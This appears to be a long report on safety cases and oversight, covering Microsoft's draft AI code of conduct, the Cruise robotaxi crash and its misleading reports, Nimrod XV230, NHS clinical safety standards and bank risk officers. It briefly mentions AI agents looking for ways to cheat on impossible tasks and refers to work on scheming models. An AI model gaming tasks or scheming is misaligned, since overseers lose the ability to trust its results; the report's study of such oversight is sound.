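In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), from THE Journal, reports that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The code would therefore prohibit what the OpenAI agents did when they looked for ways to cheat on impossible tasks.

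Microsoft had not used the draft code in training when it appeared, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. That version will cover Microsoft's own models but not those it hosts for others. Models may not follow the code even after training, so Microsoft will need tests that try to make them break it.

The following month Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. According to *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (The Next Web, 2026), an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. The comparison is useful because companies already know how to limit what trusted employees can access, log what they do and suspend their accounts. Companies can also apply it without settling whether the model has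 bad intentions.

Nadella's argument does not oblige Microsoft or its customers to do anything. Microsoft sells tools for this purpose that let administrators give each agent an identity, require approval for irreversible actions, and block an agent that misbehaves, but customers choose whether to use them.

### Amazon and Google

Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud also host other developers' models and know little about what their customers use them for. Both forbid certain uses in their terms and rely heavily on automated detection. In 2025, according to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for hosted models, classifiers looked for harmful content and suspicious patterns without any employee reading the requests. Amazon could then ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access. According to Google's documentation for its equivalent service, Google could store suspicious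 requests and have authorised staff read them, although it exempted some business customers. Amazon's method protects privacy better, but a person who can read the request is more likely to tell a security researcher from a criminal.

The companies' frontier frameworks add little protection here. In the passage METR quotes, Amazon's thresholds apply to "an Amazon frontier model", so a customer who uses an Anthropic model through Bedrock depends mainly on Anthropic's assessment of it.

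The larger difference may lie in the contracts. Google and Amazon have jointly supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus. In October 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the contract forbids the companies to suspend Israel's access, even for uses that break their ordinary rules. Both companies denied that the contract helped them evade legal obligations. If the report is right, they gave up their stop authority when they signed, and could not have done what Microsoft did that September without breaching the agreement, however good their internal reviews were.

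## Cruise and the English health service: safety cases kept by deployers

A deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, sees much more of how people use it than a cloud provider does, because its staff and the public deal with the system every day. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), built and ran driverless taxis. English hospitals buy much of their software, and the law requires them to write their own safety cases for it.

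### The collision of 2 October 2023

Cruise (2024) filed two reports with a California regulator on the worst accident in its history. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company knew and what it told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car. At 9:29 pm, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi with nobody in it. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

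Exponent found no broken part and no software fault. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected little of the woman except a raised leg, so the system located her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. It was already in the outermost lane, but a labelling error in its map kept it from treating that lane as an acceptable place to stop. It stopped only when its wheels began to turn at different speeds.

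In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses Exponent's data to argue that the car would have missed the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent was less sure that the car could have avoided the first impact. They agree about the car's second movement, since Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

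### Who knew that the car had dragged her

| Time | Who knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 9:29 pm | Remote operators in Arizona, who connected within five seconds | Cruise rated the accident a minor collision |
| About 10:15 pm | A contractor at the scene, who found blood and skin two to three car lengths from the car | The contractor's photos reached a company database by 2:23 am |
| 2:14 am | Nobody, although the full video was ready | Staff got no alert about it until 6:28 am |
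| 3:45 am | An engineering director, who worked it out from the remote operators' data | The director posted it in a chat channel with 77 employees |
| 6:00–6:45 am | More than 100 staff, then the senior leaders | The leaders left the company's public statement unchanged |
| 12:40 pm | The senior leaders again, now with a full engineering analysis | The chief executive and chief operating officer kept the fleet running |

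The evidence for the first row is the weakest. It comes from notes that a Cruise employee took while interviewing the operators more than a week later. According to the notes, one operator said "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not question either operator because one declined and the other did not reply. If the notes are right, people working for Cruise saw at least part of the dragging as it happened, and more than six hours passed before an employee put the facts together.

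The operators were contractors hundreds of miles away, and there is no sign that the crisis team spoke to them that night. Cruise had a playbook for serious accidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined and left the virtual "war room", where the discussion soon turned to press reports that blamed Cruise for the first impact. Quinn Emanuel concluded that there was "no captain of the ship". A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise did.

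Cruise's arrangements were better on paper. The Robot Report described a safety report that Cruise had recently released, which listed a company-wide safety management system, a route for employees to report safety concerns, and an independent safety review board.

### What Cruise told regulators

Before briefing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, on the morning of 3 October, six Cruise employees met to prepare. According to the notes, the deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play the full video and wait for questions. The video kept freezing, and NHTSA did not ask about the dragging. Nobody from Cruise said that the car had moved with a pedestrian underneath, even when somebody remarked that this was the last thing anyone would want.

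Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. The written report it sent an hour later left out the dragging, although the rules required a description of events after the crash. A paralegal had drafted the report, and two senior employees had to approve it. The ten-day report also left out the dragging. Cruise included it only in the third report, after GM had urged a fuller review. Meanwhile, Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact.

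On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the department had learned of it from another agency. Eleven employees involved in the briefings later left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. It pointed out that Cruise had given NHTSA the full video within hours and had discussed the dragging with city officials the same day. In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence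 A Federal Investigation* (2024), an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for Northern California.

A company may settle a charge for many reasons, so the admission doesn't prove what any one employee intended, but it does make Quinn Emanuel's conclusion harder to rely on. The law firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors but no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noticed that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's.

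### Which part failed

The dragging ended nine seconds after the impact, so no escalation route could have prevented it. The car's design caused that part of the harm, and the purpose of a safety case is to find such flaws before anyone gets hurt. Pulling over after a collision is safe only if the car knows where the people around it are. A person under the car is a defeater for the argument that pulling over is safe. Koopman thinks the car should at least have waited for a remote operator before moving again.

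Both reports excluded Cruise's safety processes from their scope, so it is unknown whether the company's safety case missed this hazard or dismissed it. After the accident, staff discussing whether the car could have been expected to keep track of the woman used phrases such as "insane hypothetical", which suggests how someone might have dismissed the hazard.

The escalation route failed overnight, but by 6:45 am the warning had reached people with the authority to stop the fleet. Later that day the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive called the accident an extremely rare event, and he and the chief operating officer judged that the fleet's overall record did not justify a shutdown. Cruise then failed to be candid with regulators, and this did the most damage to the company. It also mattered for safety, because regulators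 might have acted three weeks sooner had they known on 3 October that the cars could drag someone. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November.

Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise set up a small crisis team with real authority, and that a chief safety officer or senior engineer, as well as a lawyer, approve every accident report. Koopman would also script the handover from the remote operators to the crisis team and have them practice it regularly. The handover seems the more important change, because even a small team can lack the facts if nobody calls the people who watched the accident.

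### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the approach behind its safety case. According to Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), such a case covers the system, how the company developed and validated it, and the test results. Waymo argues that such cases would show regulators each company's reasoning much more clearly than ordinary safety reports do.

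Waymo also publishes crash data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most | Human drivers in the same places, over about 222 billion miles |
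| Main result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that a person would normally report to the police |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer injury crashes | 35% fewer police-reportable crashes |

Waymo had about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, compared with its estimate of about 58 for human drivers. Few of the arrangements discussed so far have outcome evidence like this. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, using data from an earlier 56.7 million miles.

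The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones, so it doesn't measure Waymo against a sober, attentive driver. IIHS had to judge which of Waymo's crashes a person would have reported, and it relied on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. None of these limits comes close to accounting for an 80% fall in injury crashes.

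It is much less clear how much the safety case contributed to this record. Waymo's cars also have expensive sensors, and the company has expanded gradually from city to city. The record could look the same if good engineering had made the cars safe and the safety case had merely described the result. Measuring the safety case's effect would require comparing similar fleets with and without one, and no such comparison exists. A list of software releases that Waymo held back because of its safety case would be more direct evidence. Waymo itself uses the crash data as a check after release, and says that it decides earlier whether a car is safe enough.

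A good average can also hide a specific hazard. Before the accident, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, and the company's chief executive relied on that kind of record when he kept the fleet running. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have about 0.39 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, or about two in five million. Cruise's mileage was therefore too low to show much about severe crashes, and the record gave no evidence of how a car would behave with a person underneath it.

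### Two safety cases for one product

In England, two standards under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 cover software that health and care organisations use. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Each requires a clinical safety case and an assessment by a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety. The manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own, covering the product's introduction, use, updates and removal.

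Both safety cases draw on a hazard log, which Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to keep too. In the invented example below, an AI tool listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the draft leaves it out, and another doctor later prescribes penicillin.

| Entry | Manufacturer's log | Hospital's log |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The tool mishears speech in noise or when people talk over each other | The clinic rooms are noisy, and many patients speak through an interpreter |
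| Possible harm | Severe allergic reaction | The same |
| Existing control | The clinician reads and signs every draft | Clinicians are short of time and sign the drafts in a batch at the end of the day |
| Further control | The tool highlights medicines and allergies | Staff enter allergies by hand in a separate field that the tool can't change |
| Check | Tests on recorded consultations | A monthly comparison of 50 notes with the recordings |
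| Owner | The manufacturer's safety officer | A named consultant, with the hospital's safety officer reviewing the entry |

Suppose the tool makes this kind of error once in 2,000 consultations and the hospital holds 200,000 a year, which gives 100 errors a year. If clinicians check each draft straight away and catch 95% of the errors, 5 get through. If they sign drafts in batches and catch only 60%, 40 get through, which is eight times as many with the same software because of how the hospital uses it.

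The manufacturer could not have known this, because it doesn't see the noisy rooms, the staff shortage or the workaround that clinicians adopted to get home on time. Its argument depends on a careful human check, and the batch signing is a defeater that only the hospital can find. The hospital cannot easily measure how often the tool mistranscribes different accents, so it needs the manufacturer's evidence. Banks have long been expected to do similar checks on models they buy from suppliers.

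### How often the documents exist

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests about these documents to 239 National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025). 204 organisations replied, and 178 gave counts of their technologies, which totalled 14,747 deployments. A product used at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments because each hospital needs its own safety case.

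| Safety cases on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. At the median organisation, about a quarter of the technologies had both documents. Thirteen organisations had both documents for every technology they used. One of them used 50 technologies, so full compliance is possible on a moderate scale.

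Some organisations explained the gaps. One did not ask suppliers for the manufacturer's safety case when it bought software. Another had started clinical safety work only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A third reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or when they were developed further.

A council of clinical safety officers argued in 2024 that old systems probably pose less risk if they have run for years without trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can stay hidden for years. An error in software that calculates patients' risk of heart disease went unnoticed from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. The reply is persuasive about hidden faults, but it doesn't show that a safety case would have found this error.

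The study has weaknesses. Hospitals interpreted the question so differently that some reported three technologies and others more than a thousand. Two of the four researchers do paid work in clinical safety and could benefit from stricter enforcement. A missing document doesn't prove that nobody assessed the risk. The researchers did not assess the quality of the documents that existed, some of which may be templates with the hospital's name filled in, and they point out that safety officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training. In Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*, the chair of the safety officers' council called the findings alarming but not surprising.

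Nobody appears to have compared patient harm at hospitals that keep these documents with harm at hospitals that don't. Compliance varies widely enough to make such a study possible, but it would have to adjust for reporting, since careful hospitals probably also report more incidents.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* opened both standards to consultation. Oskrochi and colleagues want a central database of manufacturers' safety cases, a way for hospitals to share theirs, and outside enforcement. Outside enforcement matters most, because the duty already exists and most deployments have no documents showing that it was met. In August 2026, BMJ Group reported a further analysis by the same researchers, who warned that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

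### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also places duties on deployers, but it doesn't require them to produce a safety case. The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to decide how urgently emergency patients need care, but probably not to a tool that only drafts notes. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the national authority.

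These rules provide several parts of an escalation route, including a trigger, outside recipients and a duty to stop. Each hospital still decides how a nurse can report a concern to someone able to switch the system off. Public bodies and some private companies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. This is the Act's closest equivalent to DCB0160, although the deployer doesn't have to argue that the system is safe enough.

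Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The first group includes systems for emergency triage, and the second includes AI in many medical devices. Companies that breach their duties as deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its public bodies, so in some countries a public hospital may face no fine.

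## The Nimrod aircraft and the record of safety cases in older industries

The safety cases that English hospitals must write come from an older British practice, which Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 set up a licensing system that required safety cases at every phase.

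Most other industries still followed detailed rules. Officials usually wrote these after an accident, to require whatever would have prevented it. They could not keep up with new technology. In 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review the system. The review led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set general goals and let companies decide how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but many hazardous industries began to use them to show that they complied.

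### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the people "directly affected by the implications of failure" had to organise safety themselves. Under his proposal, the operator would use a safety case to show both itself and the regulator that its activities were safe, and would keep discussing it with the regulator afterwards. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 turned this into law, and nobody could operate a platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

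Cullen reasoned that a list of rules covers only the hazards its writers thought of. A company that has followed every rule has little reason to look for other hazards, although it knows its own platform better than any official does. The drawback of safety cases is that the company making the argument for safety is the one that wants to keep operating.

Cullen saw the results of that drawback when he led another inquiry, into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. By then, railway companies also had to write safety cases. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that a senior railway inspector told the inquiry that using outside consultants to write the documents was "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any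 good. Cullen's findings began to appear in 2001, the year work started on a safety case for the Nimrod.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed from a tank, run back along the fuselage and leaked into a bay that contained a very hot air duct. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no fire-extinguishing system.

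Quite possibly, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The duct and the overflow valve were both working as their designers intended. The danger had built up in stages, with the duct in about 1969, an air-conditioning unit that used it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. A safety case is a good way to find this kind of hazard, which an inspector who checks each part separately may miss.

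The Nimrod had a safety case, completed in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009, after an independent inquiry into the wider causes of the crash. Its summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

| What the safety case stated | What was true | Who could probably have corrected it |
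|---|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither | Anyone who checked the aircraft |
| The hot duct was in use only when the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | The crews |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight | Maintenance staff |
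| Nothing about fuel from the overflow valve re-entering the fuselage | This had happened before | Anyone who read the incident records |

The leak estimate shows how poorly the document described the aircraft. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, a fleet would have to fly 26 million hours a year to have one leak a fortnight, which is equivalent to about 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night.

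The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors, but they took no part in the work. Very few of them knew the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

### Who signed it off

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

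BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had finished dealing with them, and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and the review found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

The customer's project team could have found out by reading the reports, but it had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read them carefully and signed them off anyway. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, also signed off, without having read any of them. The manufacturer, the customer and QinetiQ had therefore all approved a document that listed the fatal hazard, H73, by number. The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

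### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who held that belief treated the safety case as paperwork. To them, an open hazard meant only that a form was incomplete, and reading the reports closely would have seemed a waste of time.

The belief had some basis, because thirty years without this kind of fire is evidence that it was unlikely in any one year. But for some of those years the Nimrod had no permanent refuelling equipment, its seals were newer and its workload was lighter. The RAF used its Nimrods much more heavily from the late 1990s and kept postponing their retirement. Staff had also got used to fuel leaks. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The review says this should have been a "wake up call".

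Pressure to cut costs made the belief convenient. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation set out to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Over the same period the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full audits of airworthiness and removed a senior tier of supervision above the project team. The team's leader said he had felt "abandoned". A former senior officer recalled that by 2004 ambitious people needed to manage their budgets well, whereas before they had needed to manage airworthiness well.

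In 1998 an official review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people, declining experience and falling morale, and that this endangered safe flying. Its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment" in the notes of a meeting that September. Like OpenAI's testers who thought that GPT-4o felt slightly off, the people closest to the problem had no measurements that would satisfy those above them. Some of those measurements could have been collected for the Nimrod, but nobody was tracking the trend in fuel leaks.

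The review concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. Preparing one would probably have revealed the hazard, since the facts were available, but someone would then have had to pay for changes or restrict how the aircraft flew, at a time when the ministry was rewarding savings.

### Haddon-Cave's recommendations

Haddon-Cave blamed the way the armed forces used safety cases in general. The documents were too long, gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones, and sat on shelves afterwards. They had led to "paper safety" and made people feel safer than they were. But he still considered the method invaluable and made six recommendations about it:

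- The ministry should keep safety cases but slim them down, with one concise document and one risk register for each type of aircraft or other equipment, maintained throughout its life.
- It should call them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety.
- The armed forces and their regulator should write and maintain them, and no longer leave this to industry.
- Front-line crews and maintenance staff should have a major role.
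- The rules should require the documents to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".
- The official definition should become "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

The third and fourth recommendations most directly address what went wrong on the Nimrod, because crews and maintenance staff knew the facts that the document got wrong. Renaming the document would have helped much less. But the regulator was to own each risk case, which would make it harder for it to challenge the document as an outsider.

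The government accepted much of the wider review. In December 2009 the defence secretary announced a new military aviation authority and changes to the management of airworthiness, as UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered the term "risk case" but rejected it, and the new authority's manual still defines a safety case as a compelling argument that a system is safe.

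Some of the old problems lasted longer. The manual, which cites documents from as late as 2018, states that safety cases for military aircraft are too often collections of evidence that are not connected to a claim. The authority's own audits found a poor understanding of what a good safety case requires. A famous disaster that killed 14 people and the creation of a new regulator did not fix these problems within about a decade, so AI developers should not expect to produce good safety cases by copying the format.

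### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can miss a fatal hazard, but it isn't evidence of how often good ones have prevented accidents, since prevented accidents don't lead to public inquiries.

The North Sea is a better place to look for outcome evidence, because oil and gas leaks are common enough to count and can lead to a disaster like Piper Alpha. Operators have reported these leaks, known as hydrocarbon releases, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) since the early 1990s. The numbers have fallen substantially, as one would expect if safety cases worked, but much else changed at the same time. The HSE had taken over from a department that was also responsible for oil production, new rules on fires and platform design came in, and equipment improved. British production has also declined since about 2000, and if leaks and activity both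 halved, each hour of work would be as dangerous as before. Since the law applied to every operator, there is also no group of British platforms without safety cases for comparison.

The HSE has also reviewed many individual safety cases. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the poor ones made assertions instead of reasoned arguments, relied on unjustified assumptions or missed major hazards. Some had no clear owner. These findings concern the quality of the documents and don't show how many platforms were dangerous as a result.

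Two reviews for NASA, the American space agency, looked at the question across industries. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases, a broader term that covers arguments about security and other properties as well as safety. Two years later, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, asked what success would even mean. Habli and colleagues list seven claims that the later report extracted:

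| Claim about assurance cases | Would it show that accidents fell? |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Only if success means fewer accidents, and a failure could always count as "unsuitable" |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | No, though a wider search might find more hazards |
| They allocate responsibility better | No |
| They organise information better | No |
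| They cope with modern certification problems | No |
| They make certification more efficient | No |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | No |

Most of the claims would matter to a manager who needs a certificate, but none is a direct claim that fewer people get hurt. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from existing literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews with practitioners about their own experience.

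Habli and colleagues call the overall evidence base "poor", a judgment against their own interest, since they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern safety case method. They also think the usual question is badly put. They would compare a safety case with the best alternative at the same price, such as more testing or compliance with a strict technical standard, because a company could spend the money on that instead. Companies are unlikely to build a system twice to make this comparison, so Habli and colleagues want researchers to observe how engineers use safety cases and test competing explanations of what writing them achieves. One possible explanation is that writing the argument helps engineers understand their system better. If so, software that generates the argument automatically might remove the benefit.

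### Can reviewers find the flaws?

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Holloway and Knight) examined three industrial safety cases and found that faulty reasoning was frequent and followed common patterns. Three documents are a very small sample, and a fallacy in the argument doesn't mean the system is dangerous. Still, the finding suggests that errors go unnoticed in real safety cases and that a trained reader can find them.

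An experiment could measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in safety cases and counting how many they find. The Nimrod safety case was close to an accidental version of this experiment, because it contained large errors and all three organisations that could have caught them signed it. They missed the errors largely because they failed to read the document, so the case reveals little about what careful reviewers would find. AI developers could run the experiment with little effort by altering a few facts in a draft before it goes to the people who approve releases.

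There is similar doubt about quantifying confidence in an argument, as Barrett and colleagues did for the promise to deal with a new cyberattack within seven days. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique gives trustworthy results in practice. The inventors of these techniques usually offer one example with a plausible answer and do not test the technique against past cases.

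### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), is the method's best-known critic. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. The Nimrod safety case fits this description very well.

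The objection extends to regulators. In a 2014 discussion among safety engineers, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that a regulator who reads a company's argument adopts the company's way of thinking and stops acting as an adversary. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why engineers who approve civil aviation designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. A later message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) accepts that, at least in the American oil industry, safety cases might produce more wrong verdicts than a system that requires specific measures, but objects to blaming confirmation bias. Another message in the same discussion adds that some companies present identical arguments for identical equipment under both systems, and that assessors approach them the same way.

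These replies, like much of the objection, come from experience and not from data. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further than either side, reporting research that found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. If that is right, it matters whether anything outside the document can compensate for the bias. Defenders of safety cases have three main suggestions.

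Adversarial review is the most obvious safeguard. Tim Kelly, who helped develop the safety case method at York, warned in 2008 that companies train people to write safety cases but neglect the skill of attacking them. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but this made no difference. Independence is useful only if the reviewer reads the document, has the time and knowledge to question it, and is free to annoy the client. The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case met at least the first two conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how two people checked every element of the argument and then criticised each other's work.

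Another remedy is to make the authors search for defeaters and write them down, so that they get credit for finding reasons why the system may be unsafe. This would probably have helped with the false statements about insulation and fire suppression. But H73 was already on the list, marked as open, and the Nimrod kept flying. A list of defeaters therefore needs a rule that nobody may sign the safety case while a serious defeater remains unanswered, unless a named person accepts the risk in writing and explains why.

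Someone has to enforce that rule, so the regulator's power to refuse a safety case matters most. An offshore operator whose safety case fails to convince the HSE cannot run its platform. On the Nimrod, the ministry was the customer, the operator and the source of the airworthiness rules, so a refusal would have had to come from inside an organisation that wanted the aircraft in Afghanistan. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists reliance on the regulatory culture among the main criticisms of safety cases. Even with strong legal powers, a regulator with few experts or little political support may accept whatever safety case it receives. Frontier AI developers mostly face a weaker check. METR can criticise Anthropic's argument but cannot reject it, and California's law does not require anyone to approve a framework.

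Nobody has shown that these remedies remove the bias, so none of this fully answers Leveson's objection. The remedies do make it less specific to safety cases, since a company that has to tick off required measures can also persuade itself that it has met them. The stronger part of her argument is that a specific measure is easier to check. An inspector can see in a few minutes whether a bay has a fire extinguisher, but may need weeks to judge a long argument about why it doesn't need one.

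### What AI developers cannot copy

Older industries start with a good understanding of how their systems fail. Engineers know that fuel burns when it touches something hot enough, and they can measure the temperature of a duct. AI developers have no comparable measurement for predicting when a model will deceive its users, and they cannot be sure they have listed the important ways it might cause harm.

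Designs also change slowly in those industries. The Nimrod's main modifications came about ten years apart, which left plenty of time to study each one, though nobody studied them well enough. Major AI models come out every few months, and they are used in more varied settings. The Military Aviation Authority explains that in commercial aviation the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline can each write their own safety argument because everyone understands the conditions in which airliners fly. A general-purpose AI model may draft clinical notes for one customer and run code for another.

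Operating history is the advantage of older industries that AI developers will find hardest to reproduce. An old fleet generates thousands of records of leaks, repairs and near misses, which engineers can use to estimate how often a part fails. A new AI model has almost no such records, and those of its predecessors may not apply to its new abilities. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that severe misalignment was unlikely partly because earlier models, trained in similar ways, had not shown it. This is reasonable evidence, and Anthropic offered other arguments too, but the people responsible for the Nimrod were reassured by the same kind of evidence. It becomes weaker the more a new model differs from earlier ones.

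## Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank and the record of risk officers in banks

Banks lose money on some loans and trades every day, so there is plenty of data on their losses. Listed banks must also disclose a good deal about their risk officers, including the pay of any who are among the top earners. Researchers can therefore check whether banks with stronger risk functions lose less, and the statistics on this question are better for banking than for any other industry.

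### Does a stronger risk function go with smaller losses?

The most thorough study is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* by Ellul and Yerramilli (2013). It covers 72 American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From each company's filings for 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli recorded:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
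- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six items into one index with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation in the data, so they did not have to decide which items mattered most. The share of companies with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished one company from another.

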